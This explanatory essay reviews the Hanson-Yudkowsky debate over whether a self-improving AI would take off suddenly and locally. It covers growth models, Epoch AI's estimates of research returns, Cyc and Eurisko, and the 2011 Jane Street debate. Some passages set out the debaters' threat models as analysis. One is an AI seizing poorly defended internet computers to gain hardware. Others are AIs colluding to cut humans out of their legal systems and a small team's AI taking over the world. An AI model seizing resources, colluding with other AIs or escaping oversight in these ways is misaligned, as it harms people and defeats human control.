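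Hanson replied that they could agree that an innovation's "oomph" depends on much more than whether it is meta. By then the two no longer disputed the ranking. LessWrong later included *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* in a series of old posts, and the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* still attributes the predictions to Yudkowsky and says they seem to be false.

Yudkowsky thought that even an obvious improvement to the meta level might be hard to see in the historical record. He expected sex to spread useful adaptations faster and to increase the amount of genetic information a species can maintain. But sex also binds animals into populations that share genes, so he could not tell whether it should lead to more species or fewer. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to history, he needed some other data. Yudkowsky said that depended on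 how much weight he wanted to put on the concepts. Forecasting a doubling time would require a close fit to data, he argued, but he was asking only "obvious questions", such as whether the curves fall into the narrow range that would make a takeoff smooth. Yet judging that the range is narrow, or that history points outside it, also requires knowing a good deal about the curves.

### Farming in both measures

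Hanson considered farming a major event because growth rates rose when it arrived, and he used the word "farming" for whatever caused that rise. He attributed the rise to people slowly learning how to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live off one place instead of wandering.

Yudkowsky did not think of farming when he listed major innovations. Asked to account for it, he said that the discovery that seeds grow into plants had no direct significance for optimization, but that farming eventually put more brains, and more specialised ones, to work on new inventions. In his account, farming fed perhaps a hundred times as many people as hunting. These people were worse nourished than hunters and may have thought slightly worse, but there were far more of them. Tax collectors later seized farming surpluses, and so governments, cities and specialised trades arose, followed by writing.

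Hanson's objection about writing does not apply to this account, in which farming leads to writing. He later granted that writing was part of the cascade of changes. He thought specialisation was a more promising main cause of the faster growth, though he still found that hard to see. Both accounts can be true, but Hanson's growth rates do not show whether people had become better at inventing things, and Yudkowsky's search power does not show how many people there were to feed.

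Growth and optimization power can move in opposite directions. Yudkowsky imagined a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy a day. It will replace the old wolves, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land can feed only about 91% as many wolves as before. The population shrinks even though the wolves' design has improved. New weapons may have reduced human populations in the same way.

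Converting one measure into the other requires a formula for how much search a given population performs. Yudkowsky said the speed of optimization depends on the quality of the nearby opportunities, the resources available and how efficiently the optimizer uses them. For one simple kind of evolution, he guessed that speed rises with the logarithm of population, up to a limit, though he said he was just eyeballing it. Going from ten thousand animals to a million would then make evolution only one and a half times as fast. He had no formula for human inventors, so he could not calculate how large an event farming was by his own measure.

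### Folding the graph in on itself

Yudkowsky ultimately based his forecast on how much fixed optimizers had achieved, rather than on past changes to the meta level. He asked what would happen if those optimizers stopped being fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December, pages 235 to 252) gives the full argument.

Yudkowsky began with a bond. If its owner spends the interest, the total received grows by the same amount each year, and *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on how much has already accumulated, and the equation becomes

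d*y*/d*t* = *my*,

whose solution is exponential. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year yields $300 of interest over thirty years to an owner who spends it, and about $1,645 to one who reinvests it every year. In general, growth as a function of time, *y* = *f*(*t*), has turned into growth as a function of the current level, d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*).

Yudkowsky expected the same change in AI. Suppose somebody asks an AI to find a better way of storing and retrieving memories. It can treat this as an ordinary problem, like writing a chess program. But if the AI stores its own memories by the old method, it can install the new one in itself and be better equipped for the next problem, which turns its object level into its meta level.

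Yudkowsky argued that natural selection, applying roughly constant pressure, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains then hardly changed, but they produced knowledge and technology at an exponential rate or slightly faster. If that knowledge and technology were used to improve the brain that produced them, he argued, progress should either stop almost at once or explode.

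Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that stopped. A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can optimize itself once and run perhaps 50% faster, but a second pass gains nothing. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for making rules. It improved for a while and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought an AI in its infancy would stall in the same way unless its programmers kept improving it. For progress to continue at a pace people would find gradual, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought it very narrow.

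His model for such a threshold was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from graphite and uranium under a Chicago sports field in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. On 2 December the team pulled out a control rod in stages. Each time the radiation rose and levelled off, until they pulled the rod out another twelve inches and the radiation kept rising. At that point *k* was 1.0006. Over many rounds of splitting, the small difference between 1.0006 and 0.9994 becomes large.

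| Starting from 1,000 neutrons | *k* = 0.9994 | *k* = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 rounds | 549 | 1,822 |
| After 10,000 rounds | 2.5 | about 403,000 |

The reactor shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce two very different outcomes, but it is weaker support for the rest of the argument. Above the threshold, Fermi's neutrons doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is ordinary exponential growth, the same shape as Hanson's forecast for the economy. An explosion in which each doubling comes sooner than the last would require *k* to keep rising or the rounds to get shorter. Below the threshold, a process may still produce a lot before it dies out. At *k* = 0.9994, each starting neutron leads to 1/0.0006, or about 1,667, neutrons in total.

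Yudkowsky knew the comparison was inexact. A reactor repeats the same step, but a programmer can make a particular improvement to a line of code only once. AI's *k* would therefore change as easy improvements ran out and new insights opened up others. He also expected sudden jumps that had nothing to do with recursion. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent a great many. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made its progress only ten times as fast, every later improvement would apply to all the new hardware, which could carry the AI over the threshold.

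### The argument from hominid evolution

Whether self-improvement stalls or explodes depends on how quickly good ideas for improving a mind run out. Yudkowsky's main evidence that they do not run out quickly, at least up to the human level, was human evolution. If each advance had been much harder than the one before, it should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and he saw no sign of that. The human brain also did not need a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's, or a hundred times the computing power. It is about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Natural selection produced it without any understanding, by trying small changes to existing designs, so he thought an intelligent designer should do at least as well.

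Hanson complained that the evidence for this argument was thin. The argument also requires selection pressure to have stayed roughly constant, but Yudkowsky himself allowed that selection for better brains may have intensified over the last few million years, perhaps because cleverer individuals attracted more mates. Steady progress under increasing pressure is what we would expect if each improvement was getting harder.

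The next day, in *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky considered a different objection, that intelligent designers might pick the easy improvements first and then slow down, even though blind evolution did not. He dismissed this as a curve invented "out of thin air" to get a gentle takeoff. He had a point that assuming exactly the right curve is convenient. But economists who study research have measured something similar in many fields, where it takes more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

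### What the equation shows

Yudkowsky did not think that anyone could solve equations like these to describe a real AI. They are simple enough to check whether a feedback loop must stall or explode. Take

d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*a*,

where *y* is the AI's ability and *a* indicates how strongly ability helps to produce more of it. Starting from *y* = 1, a value of *a* below, at and above 1 gives the following.

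| *a* | Solution | *y* at *t* = 1 | *y* at *t* = 1.9 | *y* at *t* = 10 | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 | 1.41 times the last |
| 1 | *e*^*t* | 2.72 | 6.7 | 22,026 | same as the last |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − *t*/2)² | 4 | 400 | infinite at *t* = 2 | 0.71 times the last |

Yudkowsky was right that the loop can change the kind of growth, and that growth stays exactly exponential at only one value of *a*. But in the table, growth never stops, even when *a* is below 1 and the percentage growth rate falls. When *a* is only slightly below 1, the result is hard to call a failure. With *a* = 0.9, ability has risen about a thousandfold at *t* = 10 and about 26-billionfold at *t* = 100. A real stall, like the compiler's, requires adding a ceiling or letting the opportunities run out. The equation therefore allows a wide range of outcomes between stopping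 and exploding, and does not make them improbable.

Yudkowsky could answer that he meant a pace people would experience as gradual. The equation doesn't set that pace, because *t* could be in seconds or centuries. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a human might make great progress in a week even if its growth curve were flattening out. Hanson's economy, doubling every fortnight, would have *a* = 1 and still be overwhelming. The speed of a takeoff is separate from the shape of its growth curve, and Yudkowsky's argument from recursion was mostly about shape.

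The shape of a growth curve also depends on the unit of measurement. If *y* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, and *e*^*y* grows faster than any exponential. All three may describe the same machine. Chess has this problem with Elo ratings. At any level of play, a lead of 400 rating points means scoring about ten times as many game points as the opponent. In a comment that Yudkowsky took up, Michael Vassar observed that people gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, while a chess program needs exponentially more searching for the same gain. If skill were measured in odds instead of rating points, the people would be improving exponentially. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date would do so in any unit that keeps infinity infinite, but Yudkowsky said he was not literally predicting that, and physical limits rule it out.

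In a postscript to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky took back his claim that human knowledge grows exponentially. He was willing to believe that people had produced more goods since 1938 than in all earlier history, but he was not sure it made sense to say the same about knowledge. Hanson measured goods, whose growth curve has a fairly clear shape. Yudkowsky had no agreed unit for knowledge or optimization power, so "exponential" was less informative in his account than in Hanson's.

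### Whether the loop is new

Hanson replied to the recursion argument in one short comment, writing that growth had opened up new channels for growth before, and that these had led to still more growth. Whether the loop counted as new depended on the choice of abstraction, as in the hammer exchange. The important question was how similar the earlier cases were to an AI that gets smarter and can then change its design in more and better ways.

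Hanson's opening post in the main debate already contained a model of this. Tools of type A may help people improve tools of type B, which help with C, which help with A. When such a circle is short and the help is strong, all the tools in it improve quickly, but the burst usually soon runs out. Hanson counted no more than three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He also gave an example of a team that tried to start one. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a group that worked on this. The group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made the group radically more productive, even at improving tools.

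Yudkowsky thought such circles were of a different kind, because they run through human brains that do not change. He listed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, among the factors that explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He answered Hanson's comment by saying that any description too coarse to mention the new loop will naturally make the future resemble the past. He called this a weak response, like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

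Yudkowsky was right that rewriting the thing that does the thinking is different from giving it better tools, and Hanson did not deny it. But Hanson was right that this difference alone does not show how large the effect will be. Hanson had said in June that a system with full power to change itself might lack the wisdom to make useful changes, and Yudkowsky agreed about weak systems, comparing them to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. They disagreed about how much a competent system would gain from each round of changes, a factual question that has little to do with the words "meta" and "recursive".

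### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Economists already had a theory, called endogenous growth theory, that models how an economy produces its own new ideas. In November 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that economists seemed to treat new discoveries as something that black-box scientists supply from outside the economy, and he invited corrections. Hanson and another reader pointed him to the theory, and Yudkowsky retracted his claim and started reading about it.

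Yudkowsky later restated his case in more economic terms. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the technical report at the end of the ebook, identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional labour a mind gets back when it puts its labour into building larger, faster or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky proposed that people on all sides write down their curves for this return and state which ones they believe history has ruled out. In 2008 he had expected jumps and bottlenecks to defeat any mathematical forecast of a takeoff. The new proposal did not produce such a forecast either, but it partly answered Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky's concepts had no connection to the historical record.

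Researchers have since tried to estimate the return for software. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from about 2024, the research institute uses a standard equation from endogenous growth theory:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software and *E* the research effort. The larger *β* is, the more quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. A *λ* below 1 means doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the return to research effort. If effort keeps doubling, then in the long run efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort.

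If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, an AI that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*). This is the earlier equation with *a* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, and *a* exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does. This version also largely removes the problem of units, because *A* measures how much research the AI can do with a given amount of computing, and that research feeds back into progress.

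Epoch AI calls the outcome "foom" if *r* is above 1 and "fizzle" if it is below 1, and sets aside the case of exactly 1. This fizzle is milder than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. If *r* is 0.83 and *β* is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 12% longer than the last. After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times as efficient, and the next doubling takes only about three times as long as the first.

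The same equation points to a weakness in Yudkowsky's summary of history. If *β* is positive and research effort stays constant, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises. Technology could grow exponentially only if the number of researchers, or their resources, kept growing too. Many more human brains were at work as science accelerated, even if the brains themselves stayed the same, so the historical record does not show that a constant amount of thinking yields exponential progress.

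Epoch AI's best data are on Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each change gains, and Epoch AI converted those points into the equivalent increase in computing time. It measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. The estimate of *r* was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is little more than one standard error away. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average rate of progress and a count of authors, and none was significantly different from 1. Two of the four measured how efficiently systems learn rather than how much computation they need to run, so the threshold of 1 does not strictly apply to them. For the US economy as a whole, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had found an *r* of about 0.32, and Epoch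 AI estimated 0.25.

Returns to research therefore seem much higher in software than in most other areas, but they may or may not be high enough for an explosion. Epoch AI did not consider its figures strong evidence that software progress could cause an explosion without better hardware. If the stock of computers also grows, a lower *r* is enough for acceleration.

All of this assumes that research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also run experiments that use a lot of computing power. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor* works out how this changes the condition. If thinking cannot easily replace experiments, a million artificial researchers sharing the same computers will soon be waiting for results. Effective research effort then has a ceiling, and progress accelerates without limit only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves.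 If thinking can easily replace experiments, the condition is again that *r* exceeds 1. Epoch AI and the research group Forethought have both found that it may, though the evidence is imperfect and varies by type of software.

It is uncertain how easily research labour can replace computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this and found in its baseline model that researchers can readily substitute labour for computing. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that they cannot. An explosion driven by software alone looks possible under the baseline model but very hard to sustain under the second.

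More detailed forecasts need still more inputs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is one such forecast, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. A commenter objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five AI lab employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds the existing data weak and the models badly specified. It considers the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments as the best way to make progress.

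## A few insights or a mass of content

High returns to software research could set off an intelligence explosion inside one company or across a whole industry, depending on who finds the improvements and who else can use them. By December 2008 both men had traced much of their disagreement to the role of insights in AI. On 7 December, in *Wrapping Up*, Hanson suspected that the whole disagreement came down to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people can find insights into it. The same day, Yudkowsky asked himself how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty".

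Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. In a chess program, each stored opening is content, because programmers can add or delete it without changing the rest of the program. The method of searching possible moves is architecture. If ability comes mostly from content, AIs will improve as an encyclopedia does, entry by entry, and the projects that can draw on the most contributors will do best. If it comes mostly from architecture, a few people with the right ideas could overtake everybody else.

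### Eurisko and Cyc

Both men admired Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that revised its own rules and then stalled, but they drew opposite lessons from it. One of its first rules of thumb, for example, was to investigate extreme cases, and it later developed one for investigating cases close to the extremes. It designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. In *. . . Recursion, Magic* he blamed its stalling on a lack of insight, because it changed its rules either blindly or by simple procedures. It stalled even though Lenat helped weed out the bad rules.

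Lenat concluded that Eurisko had stalled because it knew so little. He reasoned that an AI needs knowledge to acquire more knowledge, so people must first enter a great deal of it by hand, until the machine can read and ask questions for itself. He spent forty years building such a store, called Cyc. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes it as an attempt to capture what happens in the world using logic much as Aristotle and Leibniz knew it. Even everyday facts caused trouble because, as Lenat (1995) pointed out, they hold only by default, and some are wrong in special contexts such as heart surgery.

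In 1993 R. V. Guha and Lenat wrote that content was the bottleneck in AI, and that researchers could get only so far by tinkering with "empty AIR", short for architecture, implementation and representation. Two years later Lenat believed that Cyc would soon be able to support language understanding and machine learning, and had very high hopes for the next ten years. Hanson defended the project after those years had passed, in *I Heart Cyc* on 1 December 2008 (pages 225 to 230 of the ebook). He called the size and scope of Cyc's knowledge spectacular, but admitted that it seemed to cover only a small fraction of common sense and gave little cause to expect human-level AI soon.

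Hanson argued that anyone who thinks Lenat built the best AI system ever should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. Lenat knew Eurisko well, but it could have stalled because it had too little knowledge or because its design was inadequate. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to give Eurisko much more knowledge without changing its design, or a better design without more knowledge. Cyc could not settle the question, because Lenat had changed the design as well as adding knowledge.

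### Replacing the names with random symbols

Yudkowsky considered nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. In the comments on Hanson's post, he proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names in it with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would play exactly as before. But in Cyc, the statement that Paris is the capital of France would become something like "G17 G4 G92", from which nobody could learn anything about France. Yudkowsky thought readers had been supplying the meaning themselves. He allowed that Cyc might really understand the number four, and that it could check some simple sets of axioms for consistency.

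Hanson replied that conversation is a form of action. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a new random symbol, you couldn't converse either, so he thought replacing words was a terrible way to test the knowledge behind conversation.

Hanson had changed the test, though, by scrambling the words passing between a speaker and a listener instead of renaming the symbols inside the machine, as Yudkowsky wanted. A person in Hanson's version could still find the kitchen and cook dinner, whereas Cyc had no such abilities. But if programmers renamed Cyc's symbols consistently and translated its questions and answers, it would draw the same conclusions as before. The test therefore shows that Cyc's symbols were connected to the world only through its users, not that its knowledge was useless to them or to some later AI with its own senses. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import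 Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed.

Yudkowsky tried again with an analogy to chimpanzees. He argued that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees cannot, and that researchers should develop whichever weak abilities were most likely to lead to stronger ones. Answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best place to start. Both could have been right, since Hanson was by then defending Cyc as a reasonable bet, while Yudkowsky was still denying that it understood anything.

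### How much an insight is worth

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . .*, Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His example was calculus, which makes many physics problems much easier. He contrasted this with a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic piece by piece. They first evolve the ability to add five to things, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on until the special cases cover almost everything they meet. An observer might conclude that addition is a mass of details, although one short rule would replace them all.

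Hanson accepted that insights exist, but thought they differ enormously in scope, with a few broad ones and many narrow ones. He made a similar point about Engelbart's failure to take over the world, saying that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (7 December) criticised plans for building AI without understanding intelligence, such as filling a computer with common-sense facts until intelligence emerged, or buying as much computing power as a brain has and running neural networks on it. He conceded that copying the brain in detail or rerunning evolution would eventually work, though the second might take a computer the size of the Moon. He compared such plans to alchemy. Alchemists memorised countless things they could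 do with acid, and the work became much easier once scientists understood chemistry.

Hanson replied that some systems may just be "a mass of details", which people have to master one by one. He argued that anyone counting on future insights should ask how many they need and how often such insights turn up, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is separate from how soon a group of a given size will find them. He was right, but this distinction weakens his own example of chemistry. Chemistry has compact principles, but finding them took generations of chemists who worked in several countries and published their results.

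In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson tried to work out how many insights a takeover would need. Suppose there were twenty, and each doubled an AI's effectiveness, making it just strong enough to find the next. All twenty would multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million, which Hanson called "nowhere near enough". Three days later, in *What Core Argument?*, he guessed that the AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would need to grow by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule.

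| Growth needed | Doublings |
|---|---|
| Two orders of magnitude (Yudkowsky's low figure) | 7 |
| Six orders of magnitude (Yudkowsky's high figure) | 20 |
| Twenty orders of magnitude (Hanson) | 66 |

Hanson rounded his figure to sixty. He thought twenty insights hopelessly few, but neither man remarked that on Yudkowsky's figures they would have covered the whole range. Hanson measured growth in total capacity, something like economic output, from a machine much weaker than one person to one stronger than a world of about ten billion people. Yudkowsky started counting at the critical point and stopped at a technology that he thought would give the AI a decisive advantage.

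### Minds as cities

Hanson illustrated his view in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, a February 2010 post that the ebook's editors placed among those from December 2008. Land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because people want to be near the other people there. Hanson imagined geniuses discovering a deep theory of cities and using it to design a perfect one. People pay trillions to move in, the geniuses spend the money on even better theories, and eventually they build a war machine and enslave the world. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because cities work well by getting lots of details right. He thought minds, too, have so many interdependent parts that nobody can know enough to redesign one from scratch.

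Comparing minds to cities explains Hanson's position well but doesn't support it much, since he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether minds are like cities. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function. A new AI would also catch up differently from a new city. Hanson said that few people would leave New York for a better-planned city in the desert, because they value New York largely for the other people there. A new AI would need people's knowledge, and it could copy much of that without persuading anyone to move.

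### The Jane Street debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter in person on 29 June 2011, at a private event at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The ebook includes a transcript (pages 431 to 492). The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against it. After opening statements of about five minutes each, they questioned each other and took questions from the audience. The event lasted about ninety minutes.

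Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In it, a small team combines some deep insights of its own with published ones and builds an AI in its basement that is smart enough to reprogram itself. This reminded Hanson of Captain Nemo and the villains in James Bond films, who invent many new technologies on private islands. He said that in real history almost no single place has had such a lead over everyone else.

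Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were still missing, taking Judea Pearl's work on probability and causality as an example of one and comparing what cognitive scientists already understood with what they did not. "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either," he said. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be very complicated, because the human genome contains only 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it junk, which would leave at most 75 megabytes for the entire body. But 75 megabytes can hold thousands of small tricks, and the size of the genome limits only what a baby starts with. Hanson was talking largely about what people learn afterwards from a culture that has accumulated knowledge over a very long time.

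Hanson said that an AI in a basement would need a lot of powerful insights to beat the world, and Yudkowsky replied that one or two might be enough. He pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which Hanson attributed to language and culture. Yudkowsky also repeated that a mind on a computer might think a million times faster than ours, and Hanson answered that other people would have fast computers in their basements too.

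Hanson then offered a case that better supported Yudkowsky's view. A brain emulation does not work at all when it is only almost right, but works as well as a person once it is right. If the last obstacle were learning how to model brain cells, and computing were already cheap, the first team to succeed could suddenly make huge numbers of emulations. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

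Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion, which Yudkowsky defended, and 40 voted against it, siding with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 were for it and 33 against. The motion's share fell from 53% to 49%, but the bigger change was that twenty fewer people took a side. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific. It was also a poor measure of belief in foom, since someone could vote for the motion because they expected the first AI company to become enormously rich, and still think it absurd that a machine in a basement would take over the world in a few weeks.

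### Hanson's later summaries

Four days later, Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, acknowledged that contrarians usually "win" such votes and wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky's scenario required a team to build an AI around one such insight, and the AI to find further insights more efficiently than all the teams that share their results combined. Eventually, the AI would learn well enough to go from almost no knowledge to knowing more than the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson did not count the speed of silicon or the ability to rewrite one's own code as insights, because all the competing teams would have them.

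He also replied to Yudkowsky's reasons. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which might suggest a common core of intelligence. Hanson thought the correlation could come from people who are clever in different ways having children together, or from differences in brain chemistry. People also make systematic reasoning errors, but Hanson doubted that correcting them would take a new architecture, because a mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resource use. These are alternative explanations for Yudkowsky's evidence, but they don't rule his out.

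Hanson gave three reasons for thinking that powerful insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers regarded most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. And most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. This last point counts against Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few insights, but it does not particularly favour Lenat's hand-written facts, since it suggests that computing power was the bottleneck.

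In *Foom Debate, Again* (18 February 2013), Hanson agreed that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new. But he wrote that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth rates had jumped only three times, so one more factor was unlikely to produce a foom. He thought Yudkowsky's case depended on a judgment about which changes are "basic", which led the two back to their argument over abstractions.

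### Whether an advantage stays in one project

In 2011 an audience member asked why the number of insights affected whether growth would be local. Hanson answered that if you have thirty insights other people lack, and they have thirty that you lack, your advantage may be small. But if only one insight matters, he said, one team may have it while the others don't.

In a simple model, two teams compete for a number of equally valuable insights. Each team is equally likely to find any given insight, and both keep their discoveries secret. The typical lead (one standard deviation) is then the square root of the number of insights, so the advantage shrinks relative to the total as that number grows.

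| Insights to find | Typical lead | Lead as a share of all the insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | about 3 | 32% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Even with Yudkowsky's ten insights, the leading team would typically have only about twice as many as its rival. He would object that the discoveries are not independent, because an AI built on the first insight would be better at finding the second. A secretive team could also use everything its rivals published. Yudkowsky joked that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would release theirs.

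But the same audience member remarked that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast, interlinked database, and Yudkowsky said "Shh!" If ability depends on a few ideas, the leader's advantage may be large but brief, and whether it lasts long enough depends on the speed of the takeoff.

If ability depends on a mass of content instead, AIs might still fail to share it. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time and form their own concept of it. Their thoughts are then effectively in different languages, even if they run the same code, and AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange what they had learned. He observed that AI researchers in 2008 hardly ever bought ready-made knowledge for a new program, because it was easier to start from some standard examples and let the program relearn everything. He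 expected improvements to stay local for the same reason.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* (6 December) that nearly every new technology starts in a confusing variety of styles and later converges on common standards, as cars did after the days of steam. He argued that academics neglected compatibility because they wanted to write papers, but that commercial developers would try much harder to share. He thought loners starting from scratch would rarely beat an established group that pooled its improvements.

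Content would therefore favour a global takeoff only if people had to gather it slowly and could share it widely. Hanson's own em scenario fails the first condition, since a scan would capture a lifetime of knowledge at once. Yudkowsky's AI that learns by downloading the internet also fails it, although everyone else could download the internet too.

### What evidence could have settled

The disagreement was partly about words. In the comments on *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson explained that content included facts, such as the capital of France, and also anything within an architecture that helps a mind focus its attention, such as expectations about which patterns to look for. Yudkowsky, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, counted knowing to look for causes in the environment as part of architecture or something close to it. Hanson said at Jane Street that he would call most of what fills a head content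 and that Yudkowsky might call it architecture.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how many separate discoveries general ability requires and whether one team could make enough of them. Yudkowsky guessed about ten more, while Hanson expected a few important ones and a great many small ones. Researchers can investigate this by changing an AI's design while keeping its data and computing power the same, and then doing the reverse. In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson had asked for evidence of this kind, either a "dense sequence of powerful architectural AI insights" or some sign that natural selection had come across one. An AI that started with little knowledge and learned faster than all its competitors combined would have convinced him most, but by then it might have been too late to act.

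Yudkowsky also made some testable predictions. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he wrote that he did not expect an AI to improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. He also did not expect programmers to be able to push an AI smoothly through the human level and somewhat beyond while it still lacked insight into its own workings. Either outcome would have counted against his view, as would an economy of specialised AIs trading skills.

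Hanson and Yudkowsky made less progress with the evidence they already had, because neither had said in advance what would count as failure. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky called Cyc "an iota of evidence" against Hanson's view, since Lenat had put in a lot of knowledge and the system had not taken off. Hanson replied that nobody had known how much knowledge it would take, and that Cyc apparently did not have enough. Yudkowsky's appeal to missing insights had the same weakness, because he could blame any failure to build a general AI on insights nobody had found yet.

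## Words the two used differently

Hanson and Yudkowsky distinguished architecture from content slightly differently, but each could understand the other. They had more trouble with "friendly", "winner-take-all" and "total war". They sorted out one use of "friendly" within a few comments. The quarrel over "total war" began at the end of November, and Hanson was still speaking of an "act of war" on the last day of the debate.

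### "Friendly"

Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI's ultimate goals and behaviour. In *Friendliness Factors* (16 November, pages 12 to 17 of the ebook), Hanson used "unfriendly" to describe an innovation in which one competitor would come to dominate all the rest. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed things that affect how far the best firm beats the others, such as leaks of information and shared standards. He ended with advice for anyone who worried that the next big innovation would be unfriendly in this sense.

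Yudkowsky objected that he did not use the word this way. He said a mind far more powerful than any other could be quite Friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. He thought Hanson should have called the post "Local vs. Global Takeoff", and wondered whether Hanson knew Yudkowsky's position at all. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence to say that a dominant competitor gives people a reason to worry about its friendliness. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and suggested some more.

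The distinction matters because either kind of friendliness can occur without the other. One dominant AI might treat people well, and many evenly matched AIs might treat them terribly. Yudkowsky feared the second outcome too, writing on 27 November that several unfriendly AI projects might trade with one another, take off together and "eat the biosphere". Sharing and leaks would prevent a single winner but would not prevent this outcome.

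On 9 December, Hanson misread why Yudkowsky feared even a takeoff without a single winner. Yudkowsky had written that a global economy of truly selfish humans would fall apart or need far more policing. Hanson took this to be the reason for his fear and replied that economists understand well how selfish creatures can cooperate. Yudkowsky explained that he instead feared the AIs would cooperate so easily that they could agree to cut humans out of their legal systems.

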